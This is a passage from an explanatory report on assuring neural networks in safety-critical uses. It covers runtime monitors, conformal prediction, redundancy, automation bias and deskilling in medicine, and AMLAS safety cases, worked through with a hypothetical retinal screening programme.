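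Winther and Fredriksen would replace AI lane-keeping with a cable under the road for the car to follow. This system would be simple and easy to check, but every lane would need a cable. They accept that a very capable network is sometimes the only realistic option for self-driving.

### A controller that takes over

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in use and intervenes when a check fails. Winther and Fredriksen describe how engineers could add a neural network to a plant that already has a proven controller. In each cycle of reading sensors and sending commands, the monitor chooses whether the network or the old controller will run the plant in the next one. It bases the choice on the state of the plant, such as its temperature, rather than on the network's commands, because a monitor that checked the commands would reject some unusual ones that were better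 than the old controller's.

If the plant has no other safety system, the engineers have to show that the monitor will hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, and that the old controller can then keep it safe. They also have to show that neither the network nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Suppose a tank becomes dangerous at 100°C. The network can heat it by at most 2°C a minute, and the monitor reads the thermometer every 30 seconds, so the tank can warm by 1°C between readings. The thermometer may be wrong by another 1°C. After the old controller takes over, it needs a few minutes to stop the heating, and the tank warms by up to 4°C more. The monitor therefore has to switch to the old controller at 100 − 1 − 1 − 4 = 94°C. Below that temperature, the network can send any command, even one that nobody can explain.

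If the network could heat the tank ten times as fast, the monitor would have to switch at a much lower temperature, perhaps so low that the network would rarely be in control. Winther and Fredriksen consider the main question for any such design to be how fast the system can change compared with how fast the monitor can switch.

A monitor can also make testing feasible. Suppose the network heats the tank to 94°C once in 10,000 hours, and the takeover fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the takeover is no less reliable in the situations that the network causes, a dangerous failure happens once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that directly would take 300 million hours without a failure. Testing the network and the takeover separately would take only about 30,000 hours of operation and 30,000 test takeovers. The network can keep learning while in use, because the monitor works the same way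 whatever the network has learned, but if the network got worse, the monitor would have to take over more often.

Winther and Fredriksen treat needless interventions as a problem of reliability, not safety, when there is a separate safety system. This is reasonable for a plant that can shut down without harm. But people who tire of false alarms may weaken the monitor, as Uber did when it delayed its car's emergency braking by a second. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a pump is delivering a vital drug.

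Nuclear power stations reduce needless shutdowns by using three layers. A control system runs the plant, a second system steps in when needed to keep it running within safe limits, and a very carefully checked third system shuts it down if the others fail. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly at the last moment. A middle layer that doesn't try to identify objects could change lanes earlier as a precaution.

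### When the monitor has to see

The tank's monitor needs only a thermometer, but a car's monitor usually needs another neural network to detect pedestrians early enough for the car to stop. A car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres a second and needs 29 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit. If the monitor takes half a second to react, it must detect a pedestrian at least 39 metres away.

A monitor able to judge whether the road is clear may have to be as capable as the network, and then somebody has to justify trusting the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this objection to guarding. A monitor without machine learning can be checked thoroughly, but it intervenes late and abruptly. One with machine learning could act earlier and more gently, but nobody can yet give strong assurance that it perceives the road correctly. A simple program that checks the car's planned path doesn't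 solve the problem if it relies on the network's own list of nearby objects, because it would pass a path that runs through a pedestrian the network had missed.

The objection is weaker when the monitor can do an easier job than the network. The network has to tell a cyclist from a parked car to predict where each will go, whereas an emergency brake only has to detect something solid in the way, because in the last second the car can do little except brake or swerve. The sensors on Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg in good time, but the car failed at the harder job of identifying her and predicting where she would go.

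But an emergency brake covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. They also report that in tests by the American Automobile Association, the emergency brakes in current cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against side collisions at intersections. A brake that detects obstacles ahead would not have detected the woman underneath the Cruise taxi either.

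Designers can sometimes make the monitor's job easier. A shuttle bus with its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. A car could also carry several simple monitors and select one to suit the conditions, for example using radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on a highway.

A simple monitor can check that a medical scan is sharp, shows the right part of the body and comes from a known scanner, but checking for a tumour is often as hard for the monitor as for the network. Monitoring is more promising for treatment advice. A language model's process for recommending a dose may be complicated, but a one-line rule can block any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's weight.

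### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that can't check the network's answer may still be able to check whether the input resembles the training data. One way is to compare the numbers in a late layer of the network, which summarise what it has extracted from a scan. The developer stores these numbers for the training scans, and the monitor measures how far each new scan's numbers are from the nearest stored set. If the distance is greater than for 99% of ordinary scans, the monitor flags the scan and a doctor reads it without the network.

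Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans, and a technician uses an unusual scanner setting for 100 of them. The monitor flags 80 of the unusual scans and 1% of the other 9,900, so doctors receive 179 scans, of which 99 are false alarms. The remaining 20 unusual scans go through without a warning. The hospital could catch more of them by lowering the monitor's threshold, but doctors would then have to read more ordinary scans.

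The distance in this method depends on the network's own layers, which learn in training to discard details that don't help with the training examples. The monitor will therefore miss a scan that is unusual only in those details. A network can also misjudge a familiar kind of input, as KataGo did with rings even after training on them.

Detecting an unfamiliar input also helps only if the system then does something safe. Uber's software, for example, treated unknown objects as stationary.

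### Conformal prediction

A network usually gives a score with each answer, such as 90% for "urgent", but the score may be a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these scores into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the list contains the right one. For example, a network might sort eye scans into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only, with four scores that add up to 100%.

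1. The hospital collects 999 scans that the network hasn't trained on, and doctors establish the right answer for each.
2. For each scan, the hospital calculates *s* = 1 − (the network's score for the right answer). If the network gave the right answer 95%, *s* is 0.05. If it gave the right answer 10%, *s* is 0.9.
3. The hospital chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 10%. It sorts the 999 values from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (999 + 1) × (1 − α) = 900. Suppose this value, *q*, is 0.85.
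4. For a new scan, the list includes every answer for which 1 − score is at most *q*. Here that means every answer with a score of 15% or more.

If the scores for a new scan are 97% routine and 1% for each of the others, the list contains only "routine". If they are 60% urgent, 30% semi-urgent, 8% routine and 2% observation, it contains "urgent" and "semi-urgent". The guarantee is

P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

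This works because, if the new scan comes from the same source as the other 999, its own *s* is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when all the values are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case it is no larger than *q* and the right answer is on the list. This holds for any network, though a bad one produces longer lists.

The argument assumes that the new scan and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the network gives the right answer a score of at least 15% on only 70% of the new scans. The lists will miss the right answer 30% of the time, and they may be just as short as before. The hospital can restore the guarantee by repeating the four steps with scans from the new machine, but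 somebody first has to realise that this is necessary.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have a rare disease, the lists could contain the right answer for only 14% of them and 94% of everyone else, and still reach 90% overall. A hospital can calibrate separately for each disease or each scanner if it has enough cases. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need at least 999 scans in each group, because with fewer scans the method has to put every possible answer on the list.

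A clinic could use the lists to let the network handle scans with a single answer and refer the rest to a specialist. But the guarantee doesn't apply separately to the scans that the network keeps. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 scans have a single answer. A 90% guarantee allows about 100 errors across all 1,000, and if all of them were among those 600, the error rate on scans that no specialist sees would be 17%. The clinic has to measure that rate separately.

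Referral works well when most of the network's errors are among its uncertain cases. Suppose a network misreads 200 of 10,000 scans, and the 1,000 scans with the least certain scores include 150 of those errors. If a specialist reads those 1,000 and corrects the errors, 50 errors remain among the other 9,000, a rate of 0.56% compared with 2% for all the scans before referral. The remaining 50 are confident errors, like KataGo's in the ring attack. In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, even those with low risk scores.

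### Why backups fail together

A hospital could also run two networks on every scan and call the patient back if either finds a tumour. If each misses 1% of tumours and the misses are independent, both miss the same tumour in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. A common-cause failure is one in which several components fail together for one shared reason. If *p* is each network's failure rate and β is the share of its failures that the other network has too for such a reason, both fail together with a probability of about

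β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* at 1% and β at one fifth, this is 0.2% + 0.0064%, or about 0.2%. Among 100,000 tumours, the two networks would together miss about 206 instead of 10. Nearly all of these come from the shared failures, so a third network that shared them too would help very little. Even if the networks shared only 5% of their failures, they would miss about 59.

Responding to an alarm from either network also produces more false alarms than relying on one network. If each network wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and their errors are independent, the pair will wrongly flag almost 10%.

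Networks that learned from similar data are likely to share errors. If a type of tumour is rare in the data, every network has seen few examples of it. If doctors mislabelled some tumours as harmless, every network learns the same mistake. The networks can also learn the same shortcut, such as relying on a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Developers often start from the same published network and retrain it, so their products can inherit the same weaknesses. Some tumours are also faint, which makes them hard for any network to detect. Go programs share errors too, since the attack on KataGo sometimes worked against other programs.

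Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that several perception systems together are usually more reliable than any one of them, so redundancy is worth having. But like Butler and Finelli, they see no practical way to show that the systems fail independently. After the Cruise crash, they ask whether any set of test cases would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels. If not, a second network tested on the same cases would have been no better prepared for that situation.

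Components that work in different ways share fewer failures. Glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, for example. But a car that uses both has to combine their data, which can cause new errors. Uber's test car had cameras, radar and lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby blame its unstable classification of Herzberg partly on software that gave priority first to one sensor and then to another.

### Automation bias

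A doctor who checks a network's answer is also a backup, and learned in a very different way from the network. But the doctor often sees the network's answer while examining the scan, and this can lead the doctor to make the same error. This tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it is called automation bias.

To measure it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. All of the suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

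| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not after a wrong suggestion. When the suggested rating was too high, the inexperienced ones were the most likely to follow it. But the comparison is between correct and wrong suggestions, with no measure of how the radiologists did unaided, so some of the gap may be the benefit of a correct suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, far more often than those of networks in clinical use, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The result could be biased in either direction. The radiologists may have become suspicious after seeing so many errors, and might check less carefully in a clinic where the network is nearly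 always right. But they may also have been less careful in the experiment than in a clinic, because their mistakes had no consequences for a patient.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery of the brain, in 20 scans. The AI raised false alarms on some of these scans. Without AI, inexperienced readers gave those scans the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the false alarms, they did so in only seven. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This suggests that experience can protect people from false alarms, but each group read only ten scans with false alarms.

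A network can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. Readers may still do better overall with AI, because its marks help them find other cancers. MASAI's results suggest that they do, but the trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the cancers that the network missed.

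Warning doctors about the problem may not be enough. The same review reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Some received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second radiologist who sees a colleague's opinion before reading a mammogram may therefore be similarly biased.

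### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who use a network every day could also become worse at working without it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

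Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

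This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said this extra workload might explain the fall. The researchers also did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined, or how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

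With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. The patients or the working conditions may have changed for everybody, or the doctors may have become less attentive and the software only partly made up for it. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have found fewer of the less dangerous ones.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm:

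| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as much as in Poland. The less experienced doctors could also have improved through ordinary practice between the first and last phases, which were 17 months apart on average, and that improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

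The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their skill was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, though general improvement over that time could again have hidden an effect. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. But doctors who supervise a network are still using it, so the Polish result is more relevant to supervision, and it needs a randomised trial to confirm it.

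### When supervision works

A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act. Uber's safety driver got almost no warning, and even a two-second warning at 45 mph leaves only 40 metres in which to react. Winther and Fredriksen don't discuss human supervisors, but their question about how fast a system can change applies to human supervision too. A radiologist usually has that much time, but a passenger in a car that suddenly swerves does not.

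The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the network. A radiologist can get it by recording an opinion before seeing the network's answer, or by looking at earlier scans that the network didn't use. This keeps the two judgements separate, but it requires a full reading every time, and avoiding full readings is one of the main reasons for using a network. A hospital could compromise by requiring a separate first opinion only for a random sample and for the patients at highest risk. The sample would also show how often the radiologist and the network miss the same cancers.

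Radiologists get less practice at catching a network's errors as the network improves. If it is wrong once in 1,000 scans and a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year, the radiologist meets about five errors a year and may never learn that some of them were errors. A hospital could give radiologists regular feedback by scheduling some sessions without AI and, in the others, mixing in old scans with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends checking doctors' performance without AI, but only as a proposal that still needs testing.

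Finally, the supervisor has to be able to handle the number of alerts. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, so staff had to examine roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also missed two thirds of the cases, so staff still had to watch for sepsis in patients without an alert. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more patients. The model's AUROC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so no threshold could have made it easy to supervise.

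## What must a case for deploying such a system contain?

A case for deploying a neural network must state who will use it and where, what harm it could do, how often it is allowed to fail, and why the evidence shows that it won't fail more often. Engineers call this an assurance case, or a safety case if it is about safety. Writing one makes developers spell out their reasoning from test results to the conclusion that patients will be safe, so that other people can look for gaps in it. But people who set out to show that a system is safe can easily overlook signs that it isn't.

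Suppose a regional health service wants a network to screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Its 40 clinics photograph the eyes of 100,000 people a year, about 4,000 of whom have sight-threatening disease. The network would replace the trained graders who now read every photograph, and a nurse would follow its output by either referring the patient to a specialist or inviting them back in a year.

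### Claims, arguments and evidence

The health service wants to claim that the network will miss few of the 4,000 sick patients. Its evidence might be a test in which the network found 97 of every 100 sick patients. The service also needs an argument for why the test supports the claim. It has to show that the test patients resemble those in the clinics, that the specialists labelled the photographs correctly, and that the clinics will use the version the developers tested. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence.

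According to Dong and colleagues, early work on safety cases drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. British law requires safety cases for nuclear plants, and Britain extended them to offshore oil and gas after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that engineers again turned to safety cases when software began to spread through safety-critical systems. They think machine learning is now at a similar point, with no established practice for developers to follow.

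The University of York's method for machine learning is called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

| Stage | What the developers must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the network, derived from the hazards of the whole system |
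| 2. Requirements | Measurable versions of those requirements, and a check that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data, three separate data sets, and a record of how the team collected and checked them |
| 4. Learning | The trained network, a log of the main decisions, and the results of the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | Results of a separate test or proof for each safety requirement |
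| 6. Deployment | Results of testing the network inside the system that will use it |

At the end of each stage, the developers also fill in a template that links these documents into an argument. They may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. The full process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for the part of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

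Templates save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They designed AMLAS mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before use, such as image classifiers and the retinal network, rather than for large language models like the one behind Penda's AI Consult.

### From hazards to a number

In stage 1, the health service has to work out how the network could contribute to harm. Dong and colleagues use a method from the chemical industry in which a team goes through each flow of information and asks what would happen if it were wrong, missing or late. If the network's answer is wrong, a nurse may tell a sick patient to come back in a year. If the photograph is too poor for the network to give an answer, the clinic may forget to call the patient back. If the network refers too many healthy people, sick patients wait longer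 for a specialist. A correct answer can also do harm if the software files it under another patient's name.

The health service then has to decide how much harm to accept. The graders miss about 10% of the 4,000 sick patients, or 400 a year. Suppose one in 20 of those, or 20 people a year, permanently loses some sight before the next screening. After consulting patients and eye doctors, the service decides to accept at most 12. At the same rate, the whole programme can miss at most 240 sick patients a year. The service sets aside 40 of these misses for other causes, such as lost letters, and allows the network 200.

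The limit of 200 missed patients is a stage 1 requirement and would be the same for any technology. In stage 2, the developers turn it into a measurable target. Missing at most 200 of 4,000 patients requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, which allows two missed patients per 1,000 people screened. If the specialists can handle 6,000 false alarms a year among the 96,000 people without the disease, specificity must be at least 93.75%.

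AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which specify the variation the network has to cope with. Here they might include a sensitivity of 95% with each of the clinics' three camera models and for patients of every ethnic background. Without them, a network could meet the overall target while doing badly with one camera model.

The AMLAS argument for the network assumes that the stage 1 requirements are right. If one in 10 missed patients loses sight instead of one in 20, a programme that misses 240 patients a year will harm 24 of them, twice as many as the service agreed to accept, even though the network meets its requirement. The safety case for the whole programme therefore has to justify the one-in-20 figure, for example with the records of patients whom the graders missed.

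### Data that can support the claim

Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the retinal network, relevant photographs are those taken by nurses in ordinary clinics with the same three camera models. The data are complete if they cover the ways patients and photographs differ. With three cameras, three levels of picture quality, five stages of disease, four age groups, and eyes with or without earlier laser treatment, there are 360 combinations. Some will have no photographs, and the developers have to explain why this is acceptable or collect more.

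Accuracy depends mostly on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled images. When the researchers replaced majority votes with labels the specialists agreed on after discussion, the same model made 30% fewer errors. A safety case should therefore report how the specialists settled their disagreements as well as the network's sensitivity, because how they do so can change the result considerably.

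Hawkins and colleagues give DeepMind's kidney-injury network as an example of poor balance, because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. They require developers to record any imbalance and explain why the data are still good enough. They don't require equal numbers of everything, since some diseases are naturally rare.

The developers train the network on one data set and test their attempts on a second. A separate team collects a third set, the verification data, by looking for realistic cases that might make the network fail. The team keeps this set hidden from the developers, who might otherwise fix only the examples they had seen, as happened with KataGo and the ring attack.

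For the retinal network, the verification team might ask nurses which patients are hard to photograph. Suppose the nurses mention people who have had laser treatment, which leaves scars on the retina. Most of these patients see a hospital specialist instead, so the developers' data contain very few of them, but about 1,000 a year still come to the clinics. The team therefore seeks out photographs of these patients.

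### Combining the test results

In stage 5, the verification team tests the network on three groups of sick patients. It misses 18 of 600 with clear photographs (3%), 60 of 400 with hazy ones (15%) and 50 of 100 with laser scars (50%). The health service applies these rates to the patients it expects in a year:

| Group | Share of people screened | Sick patients | Missed | Missed per person screened |
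|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 0.90 | 3,000 | 90 | 0.001 |
| Hazy photographs | 0.09 | 600 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Earlier laser treatment | 0.01 | 400 | 200 | 0.2 |

The overall failure rate weights each group by its share of use:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0020 = 0.0038.

The network would miss 380 patients a year. This is slightly fewer than the graders miss but nearly twice the limit, and over half of the misses come from 1% of the people screened. A developer who tested only clear photographs would have reported a sensitivity of 97%.

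The health service can change how it uses the network instead of changing the network itself. If everyone with earlier laser treatment goes straight to a specialist, the network's expected misses fall to 180. But that figure comes from a limited test, and its upper 95% confidence limit is about 219. The service could lower this limit by also sending the 9,000 people with hazy photographs to specialists, or by testing the network on four times as many patients. If the larger test found the same miss rates, the limit would fall to about 199. The larger test is probably the better choice, because the service would pay for it once but would need the extra 9,000 appointments every year.

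### A much finer division of the inputs

Three groups are a coarse division. In 2021, Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a much finer version of the same sum, which Dong and colleagues developed further. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer, and weight the network's error rate in each cell by the probability that the next input falls there.

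The distance between the closest pair of examples with different labels sets an upper limit on the size of the cells. Each cell's weight is estimated from how densely the data from real use cluster around it. Its error rate is estimated by generating random inputs inside the cell and counting how often the network's answer is wrong.

They first tried this on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. A plain average over the cells gave an error rate of 0.30%, while the weighted sum gave 0.49%. The weighted figure was higher because the network made most of its mistakes in a part of the square where inputs were common.

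The method is much harder to apply to images. Dong and colleagues also studied an underwater robot whose camera images contain 196,608 numbers each. Even splitting each number's range in half would give 2^196,608 cells, so they used another neural network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the weights from those, and tested only a random sample of cells. The compression kept the main objects but blurred the background. Compressing a retinal photograph this way might blur the tiny spots of blood that are an early sign of disease.

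The result also depends on which inputs the researchers generate inside a cell. One of their networks, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, misclassified 8.5% of its ordinary test pictures. The model's estimate of its error rate was 32%, probably because the generated pictures contain random noise, which that network handled badly. That estimate is fair for a camera that produces such noise, but much too high for one that doesn't.

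Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, including that the data represent real use, that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, and that errors in the various estimates are independent. The most worrying assumption is that the network's most common answer is correct in any cell without labelled examples. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the model will record almost no errors there. For instance, if nobody had labelled any photographs of laser scars, the model could have counted many of the missed patients in that cell as correct answers. In the extreme case, the total would have been 0.0018 instead of 0.0038, and the network would have seemed to meet its requirement.

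Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having people label more of the doubtful cells. Their method looks more practical for records with few numbers. For a model that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs, the method gave about the same error rate as a simple test with 100,000 random samples.

### The argument for deployment

In stage 6, the developers must show that the network still meets its requirements in the clinics. The retinal case now depends on somebody sending patients with earlier laser treatment to a specialist. If receptionists forget to ask one in ten of these patients about earlier treatment, the network will grade 100 of them a year and miss serious disease in about 20. That would put the upper limit above 200 again. The health service would do better to check medical records automatically and use the receptionist's question as a backup.

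A trial could test the whole arrangement in two clinics for three months while the graders still make the decisions. It would show whether the software files each result under the right name, whether patients with poor photographs get another appointment, and how often the arrangement misses a patient who needs laser treatment. A test of the network alone would not reveal any of these failures.

The health service can now defend quite a narrow claim. For adults with diabetes who have had no laser treatment, in these 40 clinics, with these three camera models and this version of the software, the network will miss at most 200 sick patients a year. Another region that wants to use the network can reuse much of the evidence, but it has to work out its own shares for the table and test its own clinics.

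### AMLAS and two health companies

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked whether AMLAS would suit health products. They held three one-hour online workshops with each of two companies. One company made a network that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, and the other made a network that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. Neither company built a full AMLAS safety case, so the review was a discussion of the method rather than a trial of it. The reviewers included employees of both companies and one of AMLAS's designers.

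Both companies accepted the approach and already produced much of the material for other purposes. They had more trouble deriving safety requirements from hazards. Both judged safety mainly by performance figures, and the mammography company said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety. The other company wanted no missed cases linked to extreme events such as death, and an AUROC above 0.80. Only the first requirement concerns a particular harm. At an AUROC of 0.80, the network ranks one in five pairs of patients in the wrong order, and the figure doesn't show whether those pairs include the patients who died.

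Neither company set explicit requirements for its data. They used what their partner hospitals could supply, which leaves out people who don't attend them. Both thought it sensible to hide verification data from the developers, but one said extra data might be hard to get. Both also thought software should keep most of the logs, because engineers have little time to do it. One suggested recording only the changes that affect performance most. Clinicians also had little time, although Laher and colleagues wanted them involved throughout.

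The companies and reviewers also found gaps in AMLAS. It didn't explicitly require checking the network's performance for disadvantaged groups of patients, and it wasn't clear which of the four data requirements should cover distribution shift. It included too little about the hospital's part in deployment and had no stages for monitoring the network afterwards. Laher and colleagues still considered AMLAS suitable for health care, provided it came with extra guidance. The NHS has since published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, for developers to read alongside the original.

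### Assurance after deployment

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that a safety case can't be finished before a clinical network goes into use. The network changes how people work, and treatments and diseases change too, so the assumptions in the safety case can become false. For example, nurses at the eye clinics might take less care over photographs once they trust the network to cope.

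The main example is AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis. Every four hours, it analyses 48 items from the patient's record and recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2020 its developers were still testing it on old records. The record leaves out some of the fluid a patient loses, so the system might recommend more when a doctor can see the patient already has too much. Doctors may also disregard a strange blood result that looks like a laboratory error, but the system might act on it. A specification written in advance is unlikely to cover every such case.

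The retinal programme could keep checking the network by having specialists reread a random 5% of the photographs it passed as healthy, about 4,500 a year. If the network misses 180 patients a year, the specialists should find about nine of them, or 18 if its miss rate has doubled. If the service investigated whenever they found 15 or more in a year, it would detect a doubled miss rate about four times out of five. If the miss rate hadn't changed, it would investigate needlessly in about one year in 25.

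If the miss rate doubled, waiting a year to find out would mean another 180 missed patients, so the service also needs earlier warning signs, such as a sudden change in the share of people one clinic refers. The service should review any new camera or software version before anyone uses it on patients.

### Who is to blame for a missed patient?

Habli and colleagues also ask whether it is fair to blame clinicians for harm that a network causes. Many philosophers think a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood well enough what they were doing. A doctor who uses AI Clinician makes the final decision but can't change how the system reaches its recommendation and often can't find out the reason for it.

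If the system only gives advice and the doctor remains responsible, Habli and colleagues think the doctor is left with two bad choices. The doctor can work out the right treatment independently, so that the system adds little, or follow advice they can't judge. This somewhat overstates the problem, since a doctor can check advice quickly for obvious mistakes and spend more time on unusual cases. But a nurse at the eye clinic who receives the answer "no referral" can't do even that without learning to read the photographs.

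Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers included when people judge who is accountable. They accept that these two groups don't fully meet the two conditions either, because nobody can foresee everything the system will do. The danger is then that everybody shares the blame and nobody acts on it. A good safety case reduces that danger by recording who was responsible for each assumption. The service is mainly at fault if it bought a new camera without telling the developers, and the developers are mainly at fault if they knew about the laser scars and left them out of the case. A nurse who followed the agreed procedure should not be blamed for either, though one who ignored a patient's complaint of sudden blindness might be.

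### Does writing the case make people overconfident?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause an accident.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

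Defenders of safety cases reply that the authors should actively look for defeaters, findings that would undermine the claim or the reasoning behind it. The retinal case should name its defeaters before anyone knows whether they are true:

| What the case relies on | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The specialists labelled the test photographs correctly | A second panel finds serious disease in many that they labelled healthy |
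| The service knows how common each type of photograph is | Hazy photographs turn out to be twice as common, adding about 90 missed patients |
| The developers never saw the verification data | Some of the same patients appear in the training data |
| Laser-treated patients go to a specialist | The software's records show that it graded many of them |
| The network still works as it did in the test | Specialists find 15 or more missed patients in the yearly sample |

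If one of these findings turns up, the service has to withdraw the claim until it has repaired the case, which may mean bringing back the graders. A list of defeaters is of little use if the service has dismissed the graders and cannot stop using the network.

The people who write a safety case can also leave out a defeater they would rather not consider, so somebody independent should review it. Habli and colleagues quote the Health Foundation, a British charity, which found that writing a safety case helps expose hidden assumptions and makes the arguments easier to challenge. But the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and the review criticised that company too. An independent reviewer needs time, access to the data and the right to run new tests, and shouldn't lose future work by rejecting a case.

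### Are the numbers too precise?

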